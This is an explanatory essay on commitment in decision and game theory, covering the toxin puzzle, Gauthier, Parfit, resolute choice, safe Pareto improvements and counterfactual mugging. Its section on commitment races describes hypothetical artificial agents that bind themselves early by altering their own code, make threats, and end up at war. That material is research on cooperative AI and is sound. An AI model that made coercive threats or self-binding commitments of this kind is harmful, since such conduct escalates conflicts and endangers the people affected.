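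Visibly committing to a single act can leave a player worse off. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads in front of her opponent loses a dollar for certain instead of breaking even on average.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) adds that, except in degenerate games with unusual ties, if a player's best commitment is to a single act, that act and the other player's reply form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that Row commits to down, Column strictly prefers to reply with right, and Row would do better playing up against right. Row could then add a small chance of up without changing Column's reply. She would gain by doing so, which means down was not her best commitment. So in these games, if a player's best commitment gives her more than any equilibrium does, that commitment must be randomised.

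The benefit of commitment also depends on how well the other side can observe it. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. Suppose Row moves first and Column sees her move correctly 99% of the time. If he is sure that she will play down, he dismisses any sign of up as a mistake and plays right, so she can play up and get 4, and his expectation cannot last. If he is sure that she will play up, he always plays left and she gets 2, and this expectation can last.

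The argument assumes that neither player randomises. The game also has an equilibrium in which Row plays down 99% of the time, while Column always plays right when he sees down and plays right about 49% of the time when he sees up. Row's average payoff is then 2.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Noise therefore need not eliminate the gain, but it makes the gain depend on what Column expects.

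Partial commitment can be worse than none. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, consider a leader who can restrict herself to certain sets of acts but not to others. If those sets are separate intervals that together cover all her acts, her payoff is between what she would get from simultaneous choice and from full commitment. With other sets, she can get less than the lowest payoff that simultaneous choice would give her.

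### What a commitment adds to being predicted

Suppose Column can see a binding device but cannot forecast what a free person will do. He knows only that up gives Row a higher payoff, so he plays left. If Row freely plays down, she gets 1, but if she binds herself to down, she gets 3 for the same act.

The device is worth less against a good predictor. Suppose Column can forecast Row's free choice with 90% accuracy and replies to his forecast:

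Policy of down: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

Policy of up: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2

A follower of EDT or FDT plays down even without a binding device, so binding herself would gain her only 0.2. A follower of CDT plays up without one, so she would gain 0.8 and should pay up to four times as much for the device. Binding is worthwhile under all three theories if the device is cheap enough, because binding causes Column to play right.

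### What commitments cost

Row should pay at most 1 for a device that can bind her only to down, and at most 1.5 for one that can bind her to the coin toss. A forfeit may cost her much less than its face value, because she never pays it if the commitment works.

Losing flexibility can do far more harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Row will learn, after Column has moved, that playing down would reduce her payoff by 20. If the device has removed her option to play up, she averages 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1, which is less than the 2 she would get with no commitment. If it only makes her forfeit 1.1 for playing up, she normally plays down for 3, and in the emergency she plays up for 4 − 1.1 = 2.9. Her average is 2.99. Column still plays right because he expects her to play down 90% of the time. A moderate penalty is therefore better here than removing the option, but Column has to know how much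 Row could gain by incurring it.

A commitment can also cause a loss if it rests on a mistake. Schelling's buyer may believe that the seller can accept $16,000 when he can't go below $17,000. Suppose that without a commitment they would settle on $18,000, and she would gain $2,000. With the commitment, she gains $4,000 if he can accept $16,000 and nothing if he can't. She should then make the bet only if the chance that she has misjudged him is below 50%.

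An agent may also prepare for the wrong problem. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, think people should bind themselves to one-boxing even if they have no idea whether they will ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz objects with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon has investigated what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and put a million dollars in the closed box only if she would take *both* boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge. If the demon is right 99% of the time, a person committed to one-boxing in the original problem averages $11,000 in the Revenge, while a two-boxer averages $991,000.

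The commitment thus gains $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $980,000 in the Revenge, so it is worth making only for someone who thinks the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. If that is right, it supports a commitment to being trustworthy. It less clearly supports a commitment about how to choose in the box problems, because nobody has much evidence about which of the two is more likely.

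### Commitment races

Schelling's crossing letters show what can happen when both sides try to commit first. The usual model is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
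| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel gets 5, because the other driver then does better by swerving. If both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, each gets −9.

The mere possibility of such commitments can make both drivers worse off. Without it, there is an equilibrium in which each dares with probability 1/6 and averages about 2.67. Now let each decide, without seeing the other, whether to throw out her wheel, and suppose that they fall back on that equilibrium if neither does. If the other driver throws hers out with probability *c*, the options are worth

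Throwing it out: 5(1 − *c*) − 9*c* = 5 − 14*c*

Keeping it: *c* + 2.67(1 − *c*)

These are equal when *c* is about 19%. If both drivers use that probability, each averages about 2.35, and the chance of a crash rises from 2.8% to 5.4%.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences are prone to commitment races. They give in to credible threats and make threats against anyone who will give in, so each wants to commit before the others do. Being first depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which need not match the chronological order of events. If an agent's opponents can work out her commitments by modelling her, she has a reason to commit before she has thought much about what to commit to.

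Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve early on to punish bullies. One regards any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the agents meet years later, each makes a demand it considers fair, and they end up at war.

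One objection is that clever agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early stops them from thinking long enough. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program could bind itself by altering its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and the argument depends on how easily agents can make commitments that others believe.

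*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, suggested that an agent could escape the pressure to commit first by not simulating the other side until she had made her own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the scheme, and then claimed only that it might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

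### Remedies and what they assume

Schelling observed that negotiators who fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks secret, so that neither side can stake its public reputation on a demand. More recent proposals use further commitments to limit the damage from a stalemate.

A conditional commitment makes what one side does depend on what the other has committed to, as with programs that read each other's code. Such commitments can still clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two people whose programs must agree on one of three meeting times. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs disagree, both people get nothing. Each person suspects that the other's program will demand its owner's favourite slot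 but yield to a program that always insists. Against such a program, insisting is the better choice, so both people submit programs that always insist, and both get nothing.

Private information causes other breakdowns, as when a buyer doesn't know the lowest price a seller would accept. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) add a device that reveals a player's private information only if the other player's commitments meet her conditions. A seller could then disclose his lowest price only to a buyer who had committed not to exploit it. They prove that, under certain conditions, such devices allow equilibria in which no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off, even once all private information is known. The players don't need a mediator, but they must be able to trust what the device reveals.

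#### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose programs that renegotiate. Each program computes what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If some alternative would be better for one player and no worse for the other, and both programs select the same such alternative, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original instructions. For example, two people who could not agree on a slot might end up with the third one.

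The players might still disagree about which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of outcomes, which may depend on the other program. They prove that a player never expects to lose by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff she would get in any efficient outcome. This minimum is 1 for each person in the meeting example and, in Chicken, 1 for each driver instead of −9. The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly, and that each player is certain that nobody will treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate.

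A guaranteed minimum may also change what players initially demand. If the drivers knew that a crash would leave each with 1, daring would never do worse than swerving and would sometimes do better. Both might then dare and get only 1 each, compared with an average of 2.67 without the remedy. The assumption about punishment doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how players respond to renegotiation, not how boldly they play before it.

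#### Playing for tokens

Renegotiation is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and may leave someone better off, however the players would otherwise have played. Another kind rescales every outcome so that the incentives stay the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the second driver a third option, conceding, which is worth 8 to the first driver and nothing to her. She would never choose it, because swerving is always better for her. But conceding has the largest total payoff, which the drivers can share if they can make binding payments.

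They agree to play a token game first, in which each privately writes "dare" or "swerve". They reveal what they wrote, then do what they had committed to do for that combination. If the first wrote "dare" and the second "swerve", for example, the second concedes and the first pays her 3. If both wrote "dare", a lottery makes them both swerve with probability 7/12 and crash with probability 5/12.

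| What they write | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. Compared with swerving, daring now gains a driver 1 instead of 2 if the other driver swerves, and loses her 5 instead of 10 if the other driver dares. Daring is therefore worthwhile at the same odds as before. Nobody gets less than before in any row, so the drivers can accept the agreement even if each is convinced that she would have won.

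The method works only if players ignore options that are always worse than some other option, play games with the same structure in the same way, and trust each other's commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, concentrate on promises that observers can check afterwards, which courts or reputations could enforce. In their example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Using tokens and a lottery over outcomes that they would not otherwise reach, the countries can raise the second country's payoff to 2 while keeping the first's at 5, without any payments.

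Their 2026 paper extends the method. Payments make an improvement possible whenever none of the outcomes the players might reach has the largest possible total. In ordinary Chicken, with no option to concede, every outcome except the crash has a total of 6, and payments alone don't help. The drivers can instead sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, then instead of crashing they choose an outcome with a total of 6 and pay the outsider 24, which leaves them with −9 each. An outsider who expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6 will value the security at 24/36, or about 0.67. If he pays that much, the drivers' expected total rises from 5.33 to 6.

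The sale has to come before any other commitment, because otherwise the drivers could raise the price by first making a clash more likely. The outsider must have no influence on how they play, and they must not revise their beliefs about each other based on what he pays.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the methods that do not need an outsider on random two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced larger improvements than earlier methods, and produced them much more often. But the payoffs were random, so the results are weak evidence of how often real disputes would allow such agreements. The players must also agree on which improvement to adopt. Within each method, payments tended to make this harder, because players can use them to shift gains from one side to the other. Each side then has a reason to commit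 early to the version it prefers.

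## Keeping to a plan without being bound

A forfeit or a contract works by changing what the agent will later want to do. Without one, she can only form an intention and hope that others recognize it. If a sincere intention were enough, the hitchhiker could get her ride without leaving a watch as security. But she would have to intend to do something she will have no reason to do when the time comes, and it is unclear whether a rational person can form such an intention.

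### The toxin and the failed threat

The standard test case is from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983). A billionaire offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She does not have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

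She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But she already knows that drinking will gain her nothing once the money has arrived, and if she plans to change her mind after midnight, she does not intend to drink. The contract also forbids her from agreeing to forfeit her assets if she fails to drink, hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arranging to forget the terms. She also has no evidence that winners tend to drink. She may be the first person to get the offer, or past winners may have drunk less often than past losers. The scanner detects her present state of mind and doesn't forecast the act, so EDT gives her no more reason to drink than CDT does.

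Kavka's explanation is that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The person in the toxin puzzle has excellent reasons to *intend* to drink the toxin but none to drink it. People cannot intend things at will, any more than they can believe things at will, so she cannot form the intention just by repeating "I will drink that toxin."

The paradox of deterrence has the same structure, with a conditional intention. A country may be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliation would do enormous harm for no purpose. Kroon (2022), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes the moral argument that no truly moral agent who understood this could intend to retaliate. The parallel problem about rationality is that if a rational country would not retaliate, and its enemies know this, it cannot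 deter them.

Both cases make it hard to hold three plausible claims together:

1. It is rational to form the intention, because having it is so valuable.
2. It is irrational to carry it out, because doing so brings only costs.
3. If it is rational to form an intention, and nothing unexpected happens, it is rational to carry it out.

A calculation doesn't show which claim to give up. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a model to find the best action and concluded that the action it identifies as best is irrational.

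### Bratman on reconsidering

Kavka denies that she can rationally form the intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees, although his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why people should usually stick to their plans. People have little time to think, so they settle some questions in advance. This saves effort only if they don't keep reopening them. It is therefore rational to have a habit of not reconsidering a plan unless something relevant has changed.

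If the agent intended at midnight to drink and never reconsidered, she would drink. But she can foresee that she will have all morning to reconsider and a strong reason to do so. A habit of not reconsidering saves effort on small decisions, but it doesn't justify a day of illness that she could avoid with a moment's thought.

Bratman later added a test based on regret, which a plan passes if the agent would be glad afterwards that she had kept to it. Someone who planned to stop after one glass of wine will be glad the next morning that she stopped. Someone who drinks the toxin with the million already in the bank will wish that she hadn't, and leaders who retaliate after their threat has failed will not be glad that they did. The test supports keeping to a plan against a passing temptation, but it does not provide the gains of a binding device in either of Kavka's cases.

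### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) rejects the third claim, arguing that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition but irrational to act on it. Suppose a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. It is rational for the man to take a drug that makes him temporarily insane, because the robber will then see that threats are useless. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does not help convince the robber, who saw him take the drug and knows how it works. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that such acts are rational merely because they result from a useful state of mind.

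David Lewis similarly held that, in deterrence, it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. David Gauthier objected that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the intention. The billionaire likewise pays for the intention to drink, and the drinking is an unwelcome side effect.

This explains why drugs and hypnosis can be worth using, but it doesn't help an agent who has neither. If she accepts Parfit's view, she believes that drinking would be irrational, and on Kavka's account that belief stops her from intending to drink. She might do better if she could persuade herself that drinking was rational. But, as Parfit notes, it is hard to acquire a belief merely because it would be useful.

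### Gauthier's two views

Gauthier rejects the second claim, at least in some cases. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains Gauthier's early view by contrasting two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for her from then on. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement as long as she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. If people can tell the two apart, they will make agreements only with the constrained maximiser, so hers is the better disposition. Gauthier concluded that acting on that disposition is also rational. On this view, an agent should drink the toxin, and should carry out a threat that failed to deter if the threat was worth making.

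In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) replaced this with a stricter test. His main example is a farmer whose crops will ripen next week, a week before her neighbour's. The neighbour will help her harvest if she sincerely assures him that she will help in return. But she is about to move to Florida, so once he has helped her, she will have nothing to gain by returning the favour. If she chooses each action only for its future benefits, she cannot sincerely assure him, and both farmers harvest alone. Gauthier thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the agent's life, including the options it opens up. On his view, an agent should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made it.

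Suppose the illness from the toxin is as bad as losing $10,000. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $990,000, and never forming the intention is worth $0, so the agent should drink. Taking the money without drinking would be worth $1,000,000, but she cannot choose that course as a whole, because choosing it means not intending to drink.

Gauthier supports this conclusion by imagining that the billionaire would accept a physical arrangement in which straps hold the agent down all night and a timed lock releases the toxin into her mouth in the morning. Most people would think that worthwhile for a million dollars. Deciding to drink has the same benefit without the night in straps. A critic can agree that deciding to drink would be better and still deny that a rational person can do it.

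#### Threats and policies

The stricter test gives a different answer for threats. Suppose a man and his neighbour share the upkeep of a lane. He plans to stop contributing because she will have to maintain it anyway, and she threatens to let it fall into ruin if he does. Suppose also, for illustration, that shared upkeep is worth 10 to her, maintaining the lane alone is worth 4, a ruined lane is worth 0, and a sincere threat works 80% of the time.

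Threatening: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Not threatening: 4

On Gauthier's early view, she should make the threat and carry it out if it fails. Under the later test, she should not carry it out, because she would end up with 0 and could have had 4 by never threatening him. She can foresee this, so she cannot make the threat sincerely. Threats differ from assurances in that an agent has to carry out a threat only when it has failed, but normally has to keep an assurance only when it has worked. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence, but he came to think that an agent who carries out a failed threat ignores what the failure has shown, which is that making the threat was a mistake.

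The later test also prevents some useful assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, the farmer gets 5 if she and her neighbour work alone. If they help each other, she gets 8 in four cases out of five and 0 in the fifth, an average of 6.4. In the unlucky case, keeping her word leaves her worse off than if she had never given it, so under the test she should break it. The only assurance she can sincerely give is that she will help if she is lucky. That is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her neighbour, who gets 9 by working alone, so he refuses. An unconditional assurance would have been better for both of them.

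Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to policies. If the woman on the lane makes ten such threats as a policy, and eight succeed, she gets 80 in total, compared with 40 if she had never threatened anyone. She can then rationally carry out the two that fail, because the policy still leaves her better off.

A high average value is still not enough to justify carrying out a threat. Suppose a threat works 99.9% of the time, but carrying it out would mean a loss of 1,000. Making it has an average value of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, which is again better than 4. But if it fails, she would lose more by carrying it out than the policy has gained her. She should not carry it out, and therefore cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier calls such threats apocalyptic, and a threat of nuclear retaliation would normally be one.

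Policies also make the test less definite. The same failed threat can be part of a policy about this neighbour, which has left her worse off, or of a policy about neighbours in general, which has benefited her. The test gives opposite answers depending on which policy she considers, and Gauthier doesn't say how to choose between them.

#### Parfit's coconut

Parfit argues against a closely related principle about dispositions, using a case that is also a problem for the later test. A castaway shares an island with a man who tries to enslave her by threatening to set off a bomb. The two can read each other's intentions, so she makes herself into someone who ignores threats. This once saved her life, when he ordered her to do something that would have killed her. Now he threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so if she gives in she will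 soon be free.

She should obviously give him the coconut, but the test implies that she should refuse. If she had never become a threat-ignorer, she would have died long ago, so even if she refuses and dies now, she will have done better than if she had never acquired the disposition. She might have done better still to become someone who ignores all threats except fatal ones. Parfit replies that perhaps only a disposition to ignore all threats would have protected her, and that if Gauthier allows exceptions for threats, he must allow them for promises too.

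One could instead say that an agent should act on a disposition only while it is still useful to have. The castaway then survives, but the agent offered the toxin does not drink it, because her intention to drink is no longer useful once the money has arrived. It is hard to find a principle on which past benefits give her a reason to drink the toxin but don't give the castaway a reason to die over a coconut.

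The underlying disagreement is about whether a theory of rationality is at fault if people who follow it do worse. Gauthier thinks it is, if another available theory would serve the agent's aims better. A belief can be useful and false, because its truth doesn't depend on its usefulness. He argues that acts have no such independent standard, so the only way to judge a method of choosing is by how well it serves the agent. Parfit replies that someone could reward any kind of irrationality. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false.

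### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) compares agents by how they treat their own future choices. A sophisticated chooser adopts only plans that she predicts she will want to carry out. She knows that she would not want to drink the toxin, so she does not plan to drink it and gets nothing. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later carries it out because she adopted it. She drinks the toxin, gets the million and is ill for a day.

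The resolute chooser rejects the assumption that an agent should always evaluate the rest of her plan as if her life had just begun. McClennen's practical argument for this is that even on the afternoon when the resolute chooser has to drink, she is better off than a sophisticated chooser, who avoids the illness but doesn't get the money.

That argument doesn't extend to a failed threat. The woman who lets her lane fall into ruin gets 0, while a sophisticated chooser in her position, who never made the threat, gets 4. She should carry out the threat if resolute choice covers any plan that looked best when it was made, but not if it covers only plans that also leave her later self better off.

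| | Drink the toxin? | Carry out a failed threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka and Bratman | No, so she cannot rationally intend to | No |
| Parfit | No, though she should make herself intend to if she can | No, though making herself intend to may have been rational |
| Gauthier's early view | Yes | Yes, if the threat was worth making |
| Gauthier's later test | Yes | Only under a policy that still leaves her better off |
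| Resolute choice | Yes | Depends on whether her later self must also gain |

### Acting as one would have bound oneself

An agent can need a binding device even if nobody is predicting or threatening her. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

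Accepting any given piece gains her something, whatever she does about the others, and cannot turn a finite number of accepted pieces into an infinite number. She therefore accepts every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stopping after the first hundred, she would have almost 1. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that there is nothing wrong with her reasoning, and that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

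Meacham points out that "binding" could mean either that Eve has extra options that take her straight to the outcome of a whole plan, or that she has the willpower to carry out whatever she has planned. Willpower alone doesn't help her if she follows standard decision theory, because the theory requires her to accept each piece as it comes, and she would violate it by stopping at a hundred pieces. McClennen and Gauthier would regard this as a reason to change the theory.

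Meacham also rejects the general excuse that a theory's bad results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He compares it to an earlier excuse about agents who cannot randomise. The man in Damascus may wish he had a coin to toss, but he still needs advice if he has none. Schwarz, by contrast, has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind herself. He has also argued that she would be able to randomise.

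On Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. She uses her initial beliefs to rank these strategies and follows the best one, even though she never bound herself to it. Eve therefore stops after a finite number of pieces. No number is best, since one more piece always adds a little, but she can choose a number that gets her very close to 1.

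The theory resembles UDT and has causal and evidential versions. The difference matters if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. As Meacham notes, a follower of CDT cannot affect that forecast even if she can bind herself, so she still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

An agent who follows cohesive decision theory gets the benefits of binding herself in more cases than one who follows Gauthier's later test, because she never asks whether her strategy has turned out badly. For the same reason, the theory can require her to carry out an apocalyptic threat. This raises the castaway's question again: why should she care that she would once have bound herself to a plan that is now about to ruin her?

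### Son of X

An agent could avoid that question by actually changing how she decides. Suppose a follower of some theory X can do this but doesn't know which problems she will face. She can commit to acting in any later problem the way she would now want to commit to acting if she knew about it. The forum post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls the resulting agent Son of X.

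A follower of CDT has good reason to become a one-boxer before a predictor examines her. Suppose she learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday and offer her the two boxes on Friday. If she makes herself into a one-boxer on Monday, she will cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing and will very probably get the million.

If the predictor examined her on Sunday, nothing she does on Monday can affect the forecast, so by her present standards a commitment to one-boxing would only cost her $1,000. She therefore makes an exception for forecasts based on how she was before the change. Son of CDT will take one box from a predictor who examined her on Tuesday and both boxes from one who examined her on Sunday, even if the boxes and the odds are the same. She will also cooperate with exact copies made after the change but defect against copies of her earlier self. The date matters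 to a follower of CDT because it determines what the change can cause.

A follower of EDT values the change as news. If the predictor is reliable, her becoming a one-boxer on Monday is evidence that he foresaw it on Sunday and filled the box. Son of EDT may therefore one-box even if the prediction was made before she existed, depending on what the follower of EDT already knew on Monday. If she had already seen the million in the box, committing herself to leaving the $1,000 behind would no longer be good news.

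So neither successor follows FDT, since an FDT agent would one-box in all these cases. According to the post, Son of X has no reason to give anything up in a problem she was "born into", meaning one she already faced before she could change. Timing can matter a lot in Kavka's puzzle. An agent who had changed before the billionaire called would intend to drink and collect the million. Changing only after hearing the offer would look like the kind of trick the contract forbids.

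### Schmied's general commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (undated, 2023 or later), Schmied proposes that everyone should make a similar change now. The "great commitment" is to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Schmied claims that this leads to the same choices as FDT, but does not claim that those choices are rational. Schmied leaves the question of which acts are rational to decision theory, and uses "commitment theory" for the question of when people should make their future selves act irrationally. A traveller who has made the commitment could pay the driver while accepting, as CDT implies, that paying is irrational.

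One attraction of the proposal is that no one has to call it rational to accept certain death, which FDT seems to require in a case known as Bomb. Schmied makes that complaint about Meacham's theory as well. In the comments on the forum version of Schmied's essay, Wei Dai objects that the proposal gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a theory on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied replies that the proposal is mainly a way to start a conversation with sceptics, and does not defend it as the final truth.

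Schmied calls the commitment tautologically good, since it must be good to commit to whatever it would be good to have committed to. But some commitments are good only because others can see them. Row, for example, gained by binding herself to playing down only because Column could see the device that bound her. If she plays down without the device, and Column cannot forecast it, she loses by it. The great commitment should therefore cover only what would have been good to commit to privately, given what others can detect.

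Timing is another difficulty. Suppose the traveller first hears of the great commitment when she is already at the cash machine in town. Making it there costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing by the standards of either CDT or EDT, unless she expects similar problems later and cannot exclude this one from the commitment. Schmied replies that people almost never face such problems, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough to matter. But a follower of CDT cares when the prediction was made, however accurate it was. If a friend lent her money last year because she seemed honest, no commitment she makes today can have caused the loan. By her own standards, she should leave such debts out of the commitment unless paying them has later benefits.

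The commitment also requires nothing definite until she has decided which problems she is likely to face. If she thinks Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, which rewards two-boxers, is more likely than the original problem, it requires her to be a two-boxer. What other people have committed to matters too. One commenter asked, half-jokingly, whether the commitment meant always demanding $9 when two people must agree on how to divide $10. That would be a good commitment against someone who gives way, but if both people make it, they get nothing.

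Finally, she has to be able to make the commitment. Schmied compares it to telling oneself at night to get up early, which often works even if one doesn't feel like it in the morning. But someone who gets up early usually still has a reason to when the alarm rings. The agent with the toxin will have no such reason, and if she accepts Schmied's division of labour, she also believes that drinking would be irrational. Kavka thought this belief would stop her from intending to drink. Schmied hopes that a strong enough attachment to keeping faith with one's past self can overcome it, but accepts that it is an empirical question whether it would do so in a matter of life and death.

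## Effects on other branches

Resolutions and commitments don't help an agent who first hears of an arrangement when she can no longer gain from it. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a case. An honest and reliable predictor tells an agent that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet him again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

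Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth nothing, and a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

But she now knows that the coin landed tails, so paying loses her $100 for certain.

In the three-term formula, the retrocausal effect is zero because the chance of being asked is 0.5 under either policy. Paying has an expected cost of 50 from here on and a cross-branch gain of 5,000. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate for paying to be better ex ante. If his accuracy is the same under either policy, it only has to exceed 0.505.

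According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, UDT recommends paying, while CDT and EDT recommend refusing, as they do once Parfit's hitchhiker has reached town. A follower of CDT might pay to influence later predictions if the predictor kept coming back, but Nesov rules out repeat encounters.

A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more ordinary case. A lottery sells a hundred tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000. When only two tickets are left, one of them the winner, the seller calls while the agent is out. Her neighbour Bob buys one for her with his own money, and it loses. Many people would say that she owes Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. However, she has a friendship to protect, and Bob might have given her the winnings without considering whether she would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Without these two features, the case matches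 Nesov's, but it is less clear that she owes Bob anything.

Another reader imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first. If an agent has a probability *p* of meeting the second predictor and otherwise meets the first, paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%. Defenders of paying replied that she has already met the first predictor, so she can disregard the second. But this reply relies on one observation (whom she has met) while setting aside another (how the coin landed), so they need to explain which beliefs count as prior.

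In a symmetric version, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 every time, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. This case supports counting effects on other branches less strongly than it seems to, because a follower of EDT would pay even if she didn't care about the other branch. Her paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails, and therefore that she will receive $10,000 on this branch. In Nesov's original case, paying gives her no such evidence.

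### A conflict without a predictor

A puzzle by the forum user Psy-Kosh creates a similar conflict without a prediction. As *Has anyone solved Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem?* (2010) restates it, ten people who want to raise money for a charity sit in separate rooms. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one person picked at random becomes a "decider", and on tails nine do. Each person learns only whether she is a decider. The deciders answer yes or no, and the charity gets nothing if they disagree.

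| | Heads: one decider | Tails: nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | 100 | 1,000 |
| All deciders say no | 700 | 700 |

Before anyone knows her role, a policy of saying yes is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550, so the group should agree on no, which is worth 700. Now suppose one of them learns that she is a decider. This is nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so she becomes 90% confident of tails:

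Yes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910

No: 700

If every decider reasons like this, they all say yes, and the charity averages 150 less than it could have had.

The figure of 90% is a sound response to the evidence. Suppose an outsider opens one door at random, sees whether the person inside is a decider, and then answers for the whole group. She should say yes if she sees a decider and no if she doesn't, for an average payoff of 0.5 × 910 + 0.5 × 700 = 805. The outsider answers whatever she sees, whereas a person in one of the rooms answers only if she is a decider, and otherwise other people decide.

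The loss from saying yes therefore falls in the cases where she is not a decider. In those cases the coin has probably landed heads, and a policy of saying yes brings in only 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 190. Each person has a 0.5 chance of being a decider, so moving the whole group from no to yes has these effects from her point of view:

From here on: 0.5 × (910 − 700) = 105

Cross-branch: 0.5 × (190 − 700) = −255

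Her choice bears on the other branch because the deciders there have the same evidence and reason in the same way.

Some contributors to the discussion thought the mistake was in how much credit she takes. On tails, she is only one of nine deciders. If she counts a ninth of the donation in that case, the values are

Yes: 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110

No: 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140

These figures are in the same proportion as 550 and 700. On this view, the calculation that gives 910 counts the nine deciders twice, once when she raises the probability of tails on learning that she is a decider, and again when she treats all nine answers as hers to give. The correction works, but it is hard to justify in its own right, because the charity would receive the whole $1,000 and she cares about the charity, not her share of the credit.

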